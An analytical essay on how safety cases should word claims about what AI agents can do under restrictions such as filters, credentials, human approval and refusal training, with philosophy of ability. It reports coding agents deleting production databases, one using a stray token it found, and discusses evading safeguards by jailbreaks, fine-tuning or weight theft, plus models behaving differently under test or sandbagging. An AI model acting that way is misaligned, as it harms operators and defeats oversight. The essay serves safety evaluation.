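# What an AI agent can do under deployment restrictions, and how safety cases should state it

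## Models, agents, deployment restrictions and safety cases

An AI agent is a software system in which an artificial intelligence model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human help. The companies that build and use agents usually restrict them by withholding passwords, filtering inputs and outputs, or requiring a person to approve certain actions. These restrictions make it hard to say what an agent can do, because "the agent cannot delete the file" could mean either that it lacks permission or that its model is too weak to work out the command.

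The ambiguity matters most in safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use. Such an argument may rest largely on a claim that the system cannot do some harmful thing. If the claim is true only because of a filter or a missing password, it can become false when someone switches off the filter or supplies the password. Readers need to be able to tell from the wording whether the claim depends on such restrictions.

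### How a model becomes an agent

A model is a trained network. It consists of an architecture, which determines how layers of simple processing units connect, and a set of weights, which are numbers that give the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file or send a payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models from systems, giving GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

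Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software called scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model a description of the goal and a list of tools. The model produces text, some of which requests an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. The agent can act on the outside world only through the scaffolding, with whatever permissions the scaffolding has.

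Suppose a payments firm uses an agent to maintain its software, and an engineer reports that some refunds appear twice. The agent reads the code, edits it, and tests the edit on a staging system, which is a copy of the live system with made-up customers. The live system, called production, includes the database of real customer records. The agent does not have the production password. When it has a fix, it submits the change to an engineer, who reads it and approves or rejects it. The firm's deployment software, which has the password, applies the change to production only after the engineer approves it.

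Permissions are part of what people mean by an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and set four conditions for including a product: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality across tasks. To meet two of these conditions, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and had to have write access to a computer. People grant write access, so a product built on a very capable model could still fail the second test. They also found that nearly all 30 agents rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Many agents with different tools and permissions therefore use closely related models, and a limit that holds for one of those agents may not hold for another.

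### Four kinds of deployment restriction

A deployment restriction is any condition of use that limits what an agent does or achieves. The four main kinds differ in where they are applied, which largely determines who can remove them.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, for instance by rewarding refusals and penalising compliance. Refusal training fits the list of deployment restrictions less neatly than the others, because it changes the model's weights and so is present in every copy of them. It still belongs on the list because a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, which would be impossible if the training had removed the ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research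 Priorities* (2026) also notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 embodied tasks, meaning tasks for a robot or a simulated body, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

Plain instructions, such as "do not touch the live database", also depend on training, because only the model's trained tendency to follow them makes them work. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). The agent did this during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to production. Whatever form the freeze took, it evidently left the agent with enough access to delete the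 database.

A filter is a program, separate from the model's weights, that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classes as harmful. The payments firm could install a filter that blocks any command to delete database tables, although a simple filter might miss a script that assembles the command from fragments. Whoever runs the system can switch its filters off, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without them, so filters offer little protection once a developer has published the weights for download.

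Limits on tools, network access and credentials (passwords and the digital tokens that programs use in their place) restrict what a model's output can do, rather than the output itself. ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs in a virtual browser and an isolated terminal with limited network access. It is one of 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, and they found such isolation documented for nine of them and limits on tool permissions for eight. Governments have begun to recommend these measures. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, lists limiting risk in advance as its first recommendation, partly by restricting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.

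Finally, a person can approve actions before they happen, or people and programs can monitor the agent and step in. In the index, command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet browser gives the user no easy way to intervene until it has finished. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run without it. Approval also depends on how carefully the person checks the action. An engineer who approves a long change without reading it closely may miss a deletion in it.

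### Evaluations and thresholds

A capability evaluation tests how well a model or an agent performs a task. Evaluators set the task, run the system on it, usually many times, and score the results. To test the payments agent, they might build a replica of the firm's systems, tell the agent to erase the customer database, and count its successes. The count will depend heavily on whether they put the password into the replica. If the agent never succeeded without the password and nearly always succeeded with it, both results would be sound, but they would measure different things. Most public documentation covers the model rather than the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents they studied had their own system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a system. A low score should also be interpreted cautiously because models increasingly distinguish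 tests from real use and behave differently in the two.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as if-then commitments and counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A threshold for adding safeguards works only if it refers to what the model can do without them. If a developer measured the system with its filters running, good filters would keep the score under the threshold, and the developer could then conclude that the filters were unnecessary.

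### What a safety case contains

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and aerospace, car manufacturing and other industries adopted it later. The paper uses a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which requires a system to be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also refers to safety within a particular training or deployment context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also limits the case to a deployment window, during which the probability of catastrophe must stay below a set figure such as 0.1%. Extending the window requires a new assessment.

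Under these definitions, a safety claim therefore applies to a model in a particular deployment setting, not to the model on its own.

A common layout for a safety case divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. For the payments firm, the main claim might be that the agent will not erase the customer database in the next six months of maintenance work. The evidence could include access records showing that the agent's account has no production password, a search of its machine for stray credentials, and a trial in which engineers planted destructive changes among ordinary ones to see whether reviewers rejected them. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. It might be that the agent can reach the production database only through a direct connection or an approved change, that it lacks the password for a direct connection, and that reviewers will reject any destructive change.

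If a safety case leaves out the argument, a reader sees a claim with some reassuring documents under it and cannot tell that the claim depends on there being only two routes. Feakins and colleagues make this complaint about a published framework for AI, in which a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is supported by evidence but no argument. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to list the unacceptable outcomes and then justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights. Some safety cases rely on what the model is unable to do and others on what restrictions prevent, and the payments firm's relies on restrictions.

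Researchers disagree somewhat about how long a safety case stays valid. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the AI work, including that of Clymer and colleagues, for concentrating on the moment of deployment, whereas established practice maintains a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Clymer and colleagues do ask auditors to keep checking whether the case still holds and to revoke certification if it fails. On either view, someone should review the argument when the agent's permissions change.

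### Can the agent erase the customer database?

An engineer at the payments firm who answers "no" is right about the system as the firm has set it up. The agent has no password, and if the reviewers do their work, no destructive change will reach production. A security tester who answers "yes" is also right, but about what the model could do in a slightly different system. The command that erases a database can be a single short line. A model that can repair payments software can write that command, and the agent could run it if it had the password.

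A safety case can mislead readers if it contains only the sentence "the agent cannot erase the customer database". A manager who is tired of waiting for engineers to apply urgent fixes at night reads this as meaning that the model isn't capable of erasing the database, concludes that giving the agent the password carries no risk, and does so. The sentence was true when the manager read it, but it became false once the agent had the password.

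The manager meant to lift one restriction but also disabled a second, the engineer's approval. That approval covers only changes that the agent submits. With the password, the agent can connect to the database directly and send commands that never appear in anyone's queue.

An agent can cause harm without malice, as one did in April 2026 at PocketOS, a firm that supplies software to car rental businesses. The firm's coding agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent was working in the staging environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. Abdelwahab, writing from inside Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send one request, which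 deleted the production volume. Nobody had told it to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens confined to a single project.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. It also reports that the backups were deleted, but Abdelwahab explains that they only appeared unavailable, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

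The PocketOS case is relevant to the payments firm's "no" as well as to its manager. If a forgotten file on the agent's machine contained a production password, "no" would already be false of the deployed system, even before anyone granted the agent access. The case also shows that a restriction can cover one way of taking an action but not another. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. The same agent with the same token could still order the deletion today, but its owner would have two days to reverse it.

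## What it means to say that an agent can do something

The engineer says that the payments agent cannot erase the customer database, the security tester says that it can, and both are using "can" correctly in ordinary English. Philosophers have argued about this word for more than a century, mostly because debates about free will depend on whether a person who did one thing could have done another. Much of their work applies to software with little change. They use "agent" for anyone who acts, usually a human being, with no implication about scaffolding or tools.

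### Ability, opportunity or both

In *Ifs and Cans*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) separated three uses of "can". "He can" may mean that a man has the ability, whether or not he has the chance, that he has the chance, whether or not he has the ability, or that he has both and so "really actually fully can here and now". A man who reads English novels easily but had no copy of *Emma* in the house last night could have read it only in the first sense. A tennis player with no smash could have smashed a lob only in the second, because the ball was there to hit but he lacked the skill.

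The engineer who says "no" is denying the third kind of claim, while the tester who says "yes" is affirming the first, so they do not contradict each other. People also use "can" in the second sense when they talk about software, which can make an agent seem more capable than it is. An administrator who says that an agent "can delete records" may mean only that its account has permission, which leaves open whether the model could work out how to do it.

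Most later work focuses on the difference between having an ability and being in a position to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates this with a trained tennis player. When she is standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet, she has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one, since she has the training and has served many times. Alfred Mele, quoted in Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022), made the same point by saying that he is able to golf, but not just now, because his office is too small to house a golf course. Even in his office, Mele has a general ability to golf that a colleague who has never held a club lacks.

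The payments agent without the production password is like the player without a racquet. Its present ability, meaning what it can do under its actual restrictions, corresponds roughly to her specific ability. General ability matters to safety because we can use it to predict what the agent could do once it has what it lacks. If the player is given a racquet on a court, she can serve immediately, without further training.

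### Inside the model and outside it

Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes the senses of "able" somewhat differently, and her version helps show a problem with refusal training. Kittle's *Abilities to do otherwise* (2015) explains her three senses using two equally good cyclists, Tom and Selene. Tom has just finished a bottle of vodka and can hardly stand. He still has the skill of cycling, but he temporarily lacks what Vihvelin calls the narrow ability, which also requires the physical and psychological capacity to use the skill. Selene is sober and has the narrow ability. But if someone has locked her in her house, she lacks the wide ability, which requires that nothing in her surroundings stop her from cycling.

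Narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal make-up, so two exact duplicates would have the same ones. Exact duplication is a thought experiment for people, but it happens to a model whenever somebody copies its weights. Each copy has the same narrow abilities, whatever filters and permissions surround it, while its wide abilities vary between deployments.

A missing password resembles Selene's locked door. Refusal training is more like Tom's vodka, because it changes the model itself. If the training really prevents the model from producing a certain command, the model may have lost the narrow ability while keeping the general ability. Vetter and Jaster (2017) describe a similar case in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, where someone who is drunk loses the narrow ability to do a handstand but not the general one. A restriction inside the weights is not necessarily permanent,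 just as Tom's drunkenness will wear off by tomorrow.

### Two distinctions under one name

Kittle argues that philosophers who talk of "general" abilities often conflate two distinctions. One concerns opportunity. An ability is general in this sense if a person can have it without being in a position to use it, and Kittle calls the opposite "particular". The other concerns the range of circumstances in which the person would succeed. Kittle calls an ability "generic" if the range is wide and "specific" if it is narrow, so "specific" means something different here than in the tennis example.

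In Kittle's argument, four people can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song by Orbital, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use music of any kind. When no music is playing, all four lack the opportunity but keep their abilities, so all four abilities are general in the first sense. Yet Margot's ability covers far more situations than Marvin's. Opportunity cannot explain this difference, because none of them has an opportunity.

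Kittle instead explains it by arguing that every claim about a general ability comes with a set of hypothetical circumstances in which we imagine testing the person, called the ability's definitional circumstances. Someone who says "I can play tennis" means on a proper court in decent weather, and makes no claim about playing in a sandstorm. With familiar actions, listeners fill in the circumstances without noticing. On this account, a person has an opportunity when her actual circumstances match the definitional ones.

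On this account, the payments agent has the ability to erase the database when it holds the production password. It has this ability now, without the password, and the manager who supplies the password gives it the opportunity to use that ability. A counterfactual ability is an ability relative to a named change, in this case being given the password. "The agent could erase the database if someone left a password on its machine" names a different change and describes a different ability, which requires finding the password as well as running a one-line command.

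Kittle also explains when one of these claims implies another. If Dina can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds, she can presumably drive on narrow roads in fine weather, because each condition in the description makes driving harder. But if Dan, a nervous learner, can drive on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic, it doesn't follow that he can drive anywhere else. The same reasoning applies to tests of an agent. If an agent erases a test database despite a filter, it could very likely do so with the filter off, but if it fails with the filter on, the test doesn't show whether it could succeed with the filter off.

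Cyr and Swenson run the two distinctions together when they define a general ability as one that a person would exercise successfully across a wide range of circumstances. Kittle objects that this leaves them no way to describe someone who lacks the opportunity and would succeed only in a narrow range. An evaluator can make the same mistake by averaging a model's results over twenty set-ups. If the model fails in nineteen and succeeds reliably in one, the average is low even though the model has a general ability with narrow definitional circumstances. If the task is to erase a customer database, the owner will want to know about the set-up in which the model succeeds.

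### Which facts the speaker holds fixed

According to David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, to say that someone can do something is to say that it is possible given certain facts, and the context of the conversation determines which facts. Suppose that a thief has taken Jane's bike. She can ride it given only the stable facts about her body and training, but she cannot given the theft as well, even though Jane herself is the same in both cases.

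In the usual formal version, Jane can ride if and only if she rides in some possible situation that keeps the chosen facts as they are. The fewer facts a speaker keeps, the more situations remain and the more easily "can" is true. If we keep only the weights of the payments agent's model, the agent can erase the database. If we also keep its tools, its lack of a password and its careful reviewers, it cannot. If its machine also has a forgotten file containing the password, it can again.

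When people say in conversation that an agent can do something, the context usually makes clear which facts they have in mind. Context is little help to a manager or an auditor who opens a document a year later, with nobody there to ask what the writer meant.

Kittle says that a speaker's interests determine which ability the words pick out, but not whether anyone has it. This is a good answer to the worry that the theory makes abilities depend on the speaker's interests. Jane surely doesn't gain an ability because her listener has stopped thinking about the theft.

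A second difficulty is that possibility is too weak a condition for ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. It was possible for him to hit it, but he cannot hit it in the sense that matters when choosing a team. Kenny also pointed out that a person who can pick a card that is either red or black on request may be unable to pick a red one on request, and unable to pick a black one. The simple formal version wrongly rules this out. If there is a situation in which the person picks a red or black card, the card in that situation is either red or black, so the person counts as able to pick a red one or able to pick a black one. Mark Brown and others have responded by defining ability in terms of sets of situations, so that one lucky success is not enough.

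Language models make the difficulty more pressing because they usually produce text by sampling at random from possible continuations. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or a piece of one) entirely at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of printing any given text, including a command that erases a database, yet very few claims about its abilities are true.

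How reliably an agent must succeed to count as having an ability depends on the action. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds even though he almost always fails when he tries. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern. Even if an agent erased the database in only one attempt out of fifty, the firm would lose its records.

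### Would it succeed if it tried?

Another tradition explains ability through trying. Its simplest form is the conditional analysis:

*S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.*

The idea goes back to G. E. Moore, though he wrote of choosing and later versions refer to trying. Moore's example, which Austin discusses, was that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five minutes, although he had done neither. The analysis accounts for the difference because he would have completed the walk if he had chosen to, but not the run. It also distinguishes people who are unwilling from people who are unable. This makes it attractive for studying models, which may fail to do something either because they decline or because they lack the ability.

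The analysis fails in both directions as an exact definition. Suppose a woman has such a severe phobia of spiders that she cannot bring herself even to try to touch one. She would touch a spider if she tried, because she would try only if she were free of the phobia, and then nothing would stop her. So the analysis implies that she can touch the spider, when she can't. Keith Lehrer's version involved a person with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood.

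The opposite failure is to deny an ability that the agent has. The same problem arises if we define a thing as fragile if and only if it would break if struck. A fragile vase wrapped in thick padding would not break if struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the padding a mask, meaning something that leaves the property in place but prevents it from showing. Abilities can be masked too. Vetter and Jaster give the example of a person who can do a handstand but falls over when she tries one on a shaky boat. She still has the ability, although she would not do a handstand if she tried. Austin had already described missing a very short putt that he could have holed. He wrote that he did try, and that he meant he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were.

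A defender of the analysis can reply that it concerns only specific abilities, and that the woman on the boat does lack the one in question. But every failed attempt would then prove an inability. If a coin slipped from your fingers as you tried to pick it up, it would follow that you were unable to pick it up.

Testing a model with its filters running is like striking the padded vase, because the result describes the whole package. Other restrictions take effect only when someone makes an attempt. Philosophers call these finks. An example is a safety device that cuts the current in a live wire the moment anyone touches it. The payments firm could set up a fink by having a service revoke the production password as soon as the agent's account used it. The agent would then fail every time, although it had a valid password until each attempt.

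Whether something counts as a mask depends on which ability is in question. Kittle shows this with another version of Marty, who fails to memorise the cards whenever there is background noise. If Marty is entering a quiet memory competition, a sudden noise during practice masks the ability he needs. If he hopes to make money in a casino, he needs to be able to memorise cards in a noisy room, and he lacks that ability. Similarly, a filter is a mask when the question is what the model could do without it, but part of the circumstances when the question is what the system can do as deployed. In the second case, a system that the filter always blocks lacks the ability.

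Several philosophers have tried to preserve the link between ability and trying by treating an ability as a disposition, a property like fragility. On this view, S can do A if S is disposed to do A when S tries. A disposition remains even when something masks it, so the boat and the padding are not counterexamples. People who cannot try are still a problem. Michael Fara, who holds the view, replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to a condition it cannot be in. For example, he says a rubber ball nailed to the wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it. Randolph Clarke found this implausible, since the nail does not make the rubber less bouncy. Vihvelin, another defender, allows that we may call someone who cannot try able in some contexts and not in others.

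Vetter and Jaster think the problem is more fundamental. They imagine a woman in a coma that leaves her mental machinery intact but blocks every thought that could start it. There is a very good sense in which she cannot add 279 and 315 in her head, because having an ability requires being able to start the process oneself. This seems right about people, but it is less reassuring about models, because a model does not have to start the process itself. If the machinery is intact, a user may be able to start it with a prompt, and someone who has the weights may be able to retrain the model until it responds.

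The focus on trying also leaves out what agents do without trying. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter points out that people exercise abilities this way, as when someone scratches her nose while thinking about a sentence. An AI agent may accidentally erase a database by writing a clean-up script with the wrong folder name in it. A safety case has to cover such accidents as well as what happens when a model tries to do something.

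### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning. They begin by asking what the model is, because you cannot separate a thing's abilities from its circumstances until you know where the thing ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "ability" for things that act, and says that mere objects have only other kinds of powers. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models act, since their task is to make sense of how people already talk about what models can do.

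They define a language model narrowly, as the mathematical function that its architecture and weights together determine. The function takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and higher scores mark stronger candidates for the next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the procedure that picks the next token from the scores, hidden instructions that the developer inserts before the user's first message, filters on inputs and outputs, and any outside system that runs the code the model writes.

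They explain background conditions with a human example. Suppose you want to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. You have to decide how good the light will be, how long he may look at each vase and whether he may pick it up. If he does badly in a dim room, you may well attribute that to the light rather than to his ability.

The wording of the prompt is one of the most important conditions for a language model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a query, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34, from the input that an evaluator builds out of it, such as "What is 23 + 34?" The same query can produce many inputs, and models may respond to them very differently. Scores often rise when the prompt includes a few worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. "Jailbreak" prompts get answers out of models that otherwise refuse. Mirchandani and colleagues raised scores on a set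 of abstract puzzles by changing how the text was split into tokens. These changes affect a model's performance but leave its weights the same and, on Harding and Sharadin's view, its abilities too.

Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary of a model is largely a convention, and they suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. This rule is sensible for everyday comparison of models but risky in a safety case. If a developer never tested a model without its filter, the rule would favour counting the filter as part of the model, and an ability that the filter masks would go unrecorded even though nobody had shown that the weights lacked it. It is safer to count only the architecture and weights as the model, as Harding and Sharadin themselves do, even when nobody has varied the rest.

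### When success is a coincidence

A natural first definition is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds in *some* background conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe that people who work on machine learning generally understand ability this way. The definition deals well with masks, since conditions without the filter also count.

They object that it is too generous. Kevin might sort the vases perfectly because he has seen them all before with their labels on. Or he might be separating the battered ones from the well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered. In either case he would succeed reliably without being able to spot a forgery. A language model can likewise give correct sums without being able to add. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. An evaluator could write the correct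 total into every prompt and record a perfect score.

Researchers have found less contrived cases. McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They found that it relied largely on crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and that its scores dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues, studying how well GPT-4 reasons about causes, found that it had largely memorised one of the test sets.

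Harding and Sharadin's reply is to put trying into the definition. Slightly simplified, it runs:

*A model can do A if and only if there are some background conditions in which, reliably across the queries for A, the model succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing A.*

They call an output of this kind a case of the model "trying", without supposing that it involves a will or a feeling of effort. They propose a two-part behavioural test for whether an output qualifies. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the first part is to replace 23 with 24 and see whether the answer changes. The second is to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" and see whether the answer stays at 57. A model that is adding will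 pass both parts. The model told to output 57 fails the first, since it also gives 57 for 24 + 34. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will fail the second, because its answer changes when only the wording has.

An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin's procedure runs the model on many queries under several sets of conditions. She then discards every output that fails the test for trying and looks at how often the model succeeded in the rest. If it succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin warn that if she discards nearly everything, the few outputs that remain are weak evidence.

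They also acknowledge limits to the test. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, so the second part of the test cannot be applied. It may be unclear how much rewording is needed to rule out that a model is reciting something it has memorised. Behaviour also never fully establishes what an output is directed at, so researchers may have to examine the computation inside the model.

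The reply deals with copying and memorising, but the definition is still somewhat generous, because it accepts success under *some* conditions, and those can include a great deal of honest help from an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gives the payments agent a finished script that erases any database it is pointed at, and instructions for using it. The agent picks the right database, runs the script and succeeds, passing both parts of the test.

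Kittle considers a similar complaint about people, that even a mediocre tennis player could beat a grand slam champion who was anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts that this is a genuine ability, which someone who has never played tennis would lack, but says it isn't the ability to beat a grand slam champion. The agent with the script likewise has a real ability, and we can avoid exaggerating it by mentioning the script.

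### Perfect filters and perfect training

People who run a model often care more about what it will be able to do in deployment than about what it could do under the best conditions, so Harding and Sharadin define a deployment-specific ability. To test for one, the evaluator chooses queries that resemble those the model will receive in use. She holds fixed whatever the developer controls and varies only what users can vary, which for a commercial chatbot is mostly the wording of the prompt. In some customer-service products, users pick from a menu, so even the wording is fixed. When she tests whether the model is trying, she changes the input only in ways that could occur in that deployment.

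A deployment can take away some of a model's general abilities, but it can also add abilities that the model lacks in general. Kevin has no general ability to detect forgeries, but an auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has already seen could sensibly employ him to do so. The same is true of a model that has memorised every query it will receive.

Suppose the developer installs a perfect filter, better than any real one, that steps in every time the model is about to produce a certain harmful output. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model still has the ability to produce that output, but the system of model and filter does not. The filter masks the model's ability, and only the deployment-specific ability is missing. They compare the case to a vase in thick, secure bubble wrap, where you can break the vase in one sense but not in another. Both claims are true, but the claim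 about the system stops being true once somebody runs the model without the filter, which may take one click or a theft of the weights. The claim about the model stays true for as long as the weights stay the same.

It is harder to say whether refusal training removes abilities. Because it changes the weights, Harding and Sharadin count the model before training and the model after it as two models, and they ask whether the second has lost any abilities. They discuss the common method in which people compare a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. There are several reasons to think that this method usually leaves abilities intact. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour. A small amount of further training undoes it, even when nobody intends that, and suitable prompts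 get around it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the trained model tries less often but succeeds about as often as before when it does try.

Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt ever led the model to try to produce the harmful output. Harding and Sharadin think that we would then want to say that the training had removed the ability. Their own definition makes this difficult, because it may still be true that the model would produce the output if it tried, just as the woman with the phobia would touch the spider if she tried. They are not sure that this claim has a definite truth value, given how thin their notion of trying is. Their evaluation procedure can't settle the question either, because the evaluator would discard every output and have nothing to score.

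Mandelkern and colleagues propose a repair, on which a person can do A if some action is practically available to her and she would do A by trying to do that action. No such action is available to the woman with the phobia, so the account correctly implies that she is unable to do A. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin measure an action's availability by how likely the model is, under given conditions and with a given input, to produce text that counts as performing the action. A perfectly trained model would have almost no chance of producing such text, so it would lack the ability.

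This intuitive answer makes the ability depend on conditions again. Suppose that an hour of retraining would bring the probability back. Harding and Sharadin would count the retrained model as a new one, so on their account the perfectly trained model never had the ability. That distinction would not matter to an attacker with a copy of the weights, who could do the retraining. Harding and Sharadin partly acknowledge this, since they allow that if very little retraining brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model had it. In practice, an evaluator can report only that none of the prompts she tried worked. She would get the same results whether the training was perfect or a jailbreak existed that nobody had found yet, and she might also get them from a model that was underperforming on purpose.

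### What a person can do with a model

Claims about models are easy to confuse with claims about the people who use them. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can do A" from "this person can do A using the model". In their example, a model may be unable to create malware by itself while inexperienced programmers can create it with the model's help. The model might explain a technique or find an error in their code, and they would do the rest.

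The reverse also happens. The model inside the payments agent can write the command that erases the database. A clerk who can reach the model only through a chat window with a good filter cannot get the command from it, and could not run the command anyway. A database administrator who has the password can erase the database without the model.

Moore took "the ship could have gone faster" to mean that the ship would have gone faster if her officers had chosen. Austin pointed out that this reading shifts from the ship to her officers, who make the choice and open the throttle. Sentences about what a model can do often leave out a person in the same way. Somebody writes the prompt, supplies the password or acts on the answer, and the result depends partly on how much that person knows.

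Liang and colleagues, who built a large set of tests called HELM, gave every model the same prompts and treated the choice of prompt as the behaviour of users. Harding and Sharadin object that this mixes claims about what a model can do with claims about what users will get from it. To find out what each model can do, the evaluator should give it whatever prompt suits it best, however odd. Ordinary prompts are suitable for finding out what ordinary users will get, but a low score that is accurate for those users may badly understate what a skilled attacker could get.

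Some of the best-known capability thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help. In 2025, developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A model's chemistry scores may be a poor guide to how much it would help a novice, because that also depends on whether he can do the laboratory work and how well the model catches beginners' mistakes.

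## What would count as removing the restrictions

Suppose an auditor asks the payments firm what its agent could do "without restrictions". The firm could switch off a filter, give the agent the production password or retrain the model, and the agent would be able to do different things after each change. The question therefore has several answers, each describing a different counterfactual ability. Six kinds of change cover most of the cases that matter. They differ in who can make them, what they cost, how long they take and whether anyone can undo them.

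### Six grades of counterfactual ability

The table lists the changes roughly from smallest to largest. Its costs and speeds are estimates, except where the text below gives a figure.

| Change | Who could make it | Cost | Speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different user request | Anyone whose text reaches the model | Some effort with wording | Minutes | Partly: the provider can block a wording or an account once it notices |
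| Filter switched off for approved users | The provider | Vetting the users | At once, after approval | Yes, apart from what users already have |
| Added tools or credentials | Whoever runs the deployment | Almost nothing | Seconds | The access is, but its effects may not be |
| Refusal training undone | The developer, some customers, anyone with the weights | Hundreds of dollars, or a download | Hours | Only while a provider hosts the model |
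| Further training towards the harmful task | The same people, if they have the skill and data | Small to very large | Days to months | Only while a provider hosts the model |
| Weights stolen or published | A thief, or the developer | High for a thief, nothing for people who download | At once, after copying | No |

Rewording a request hardly counts as removing a restriction, because users of a public chatbot choose their own words. If one phrasing gets a harmful answer where another gets a refusal, the deployed system can already give that answer. Evaluators with ordinary access may still struggle to get past refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish a cyberattack benchmark on it. From this we learn how the model would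 respond to a user who asked as SaferAI did, but very little about how good it is at cyberattacks.

A provider can avoid this problem by switching off its filters for testers it trusts. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had this kind of access when they compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American models. They tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled, which stay on in the public versions (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Each of these closed models therefore had two deployments with different present abilities, and the published scores are for the one the public cannot use.

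Tools and credentials are often outside the developer's control. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes how several groups share control over an agent. Developers shape the model's tendencies, deployment teams connect it to tools and permissions, and operators and users handle approvals while it runs. Other people maintain the plugins that can widen its reach after release. So a developer's safety case may depend on a decision by someone who has never read it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that competition may also push companies to loosen permissions when limits are costly.

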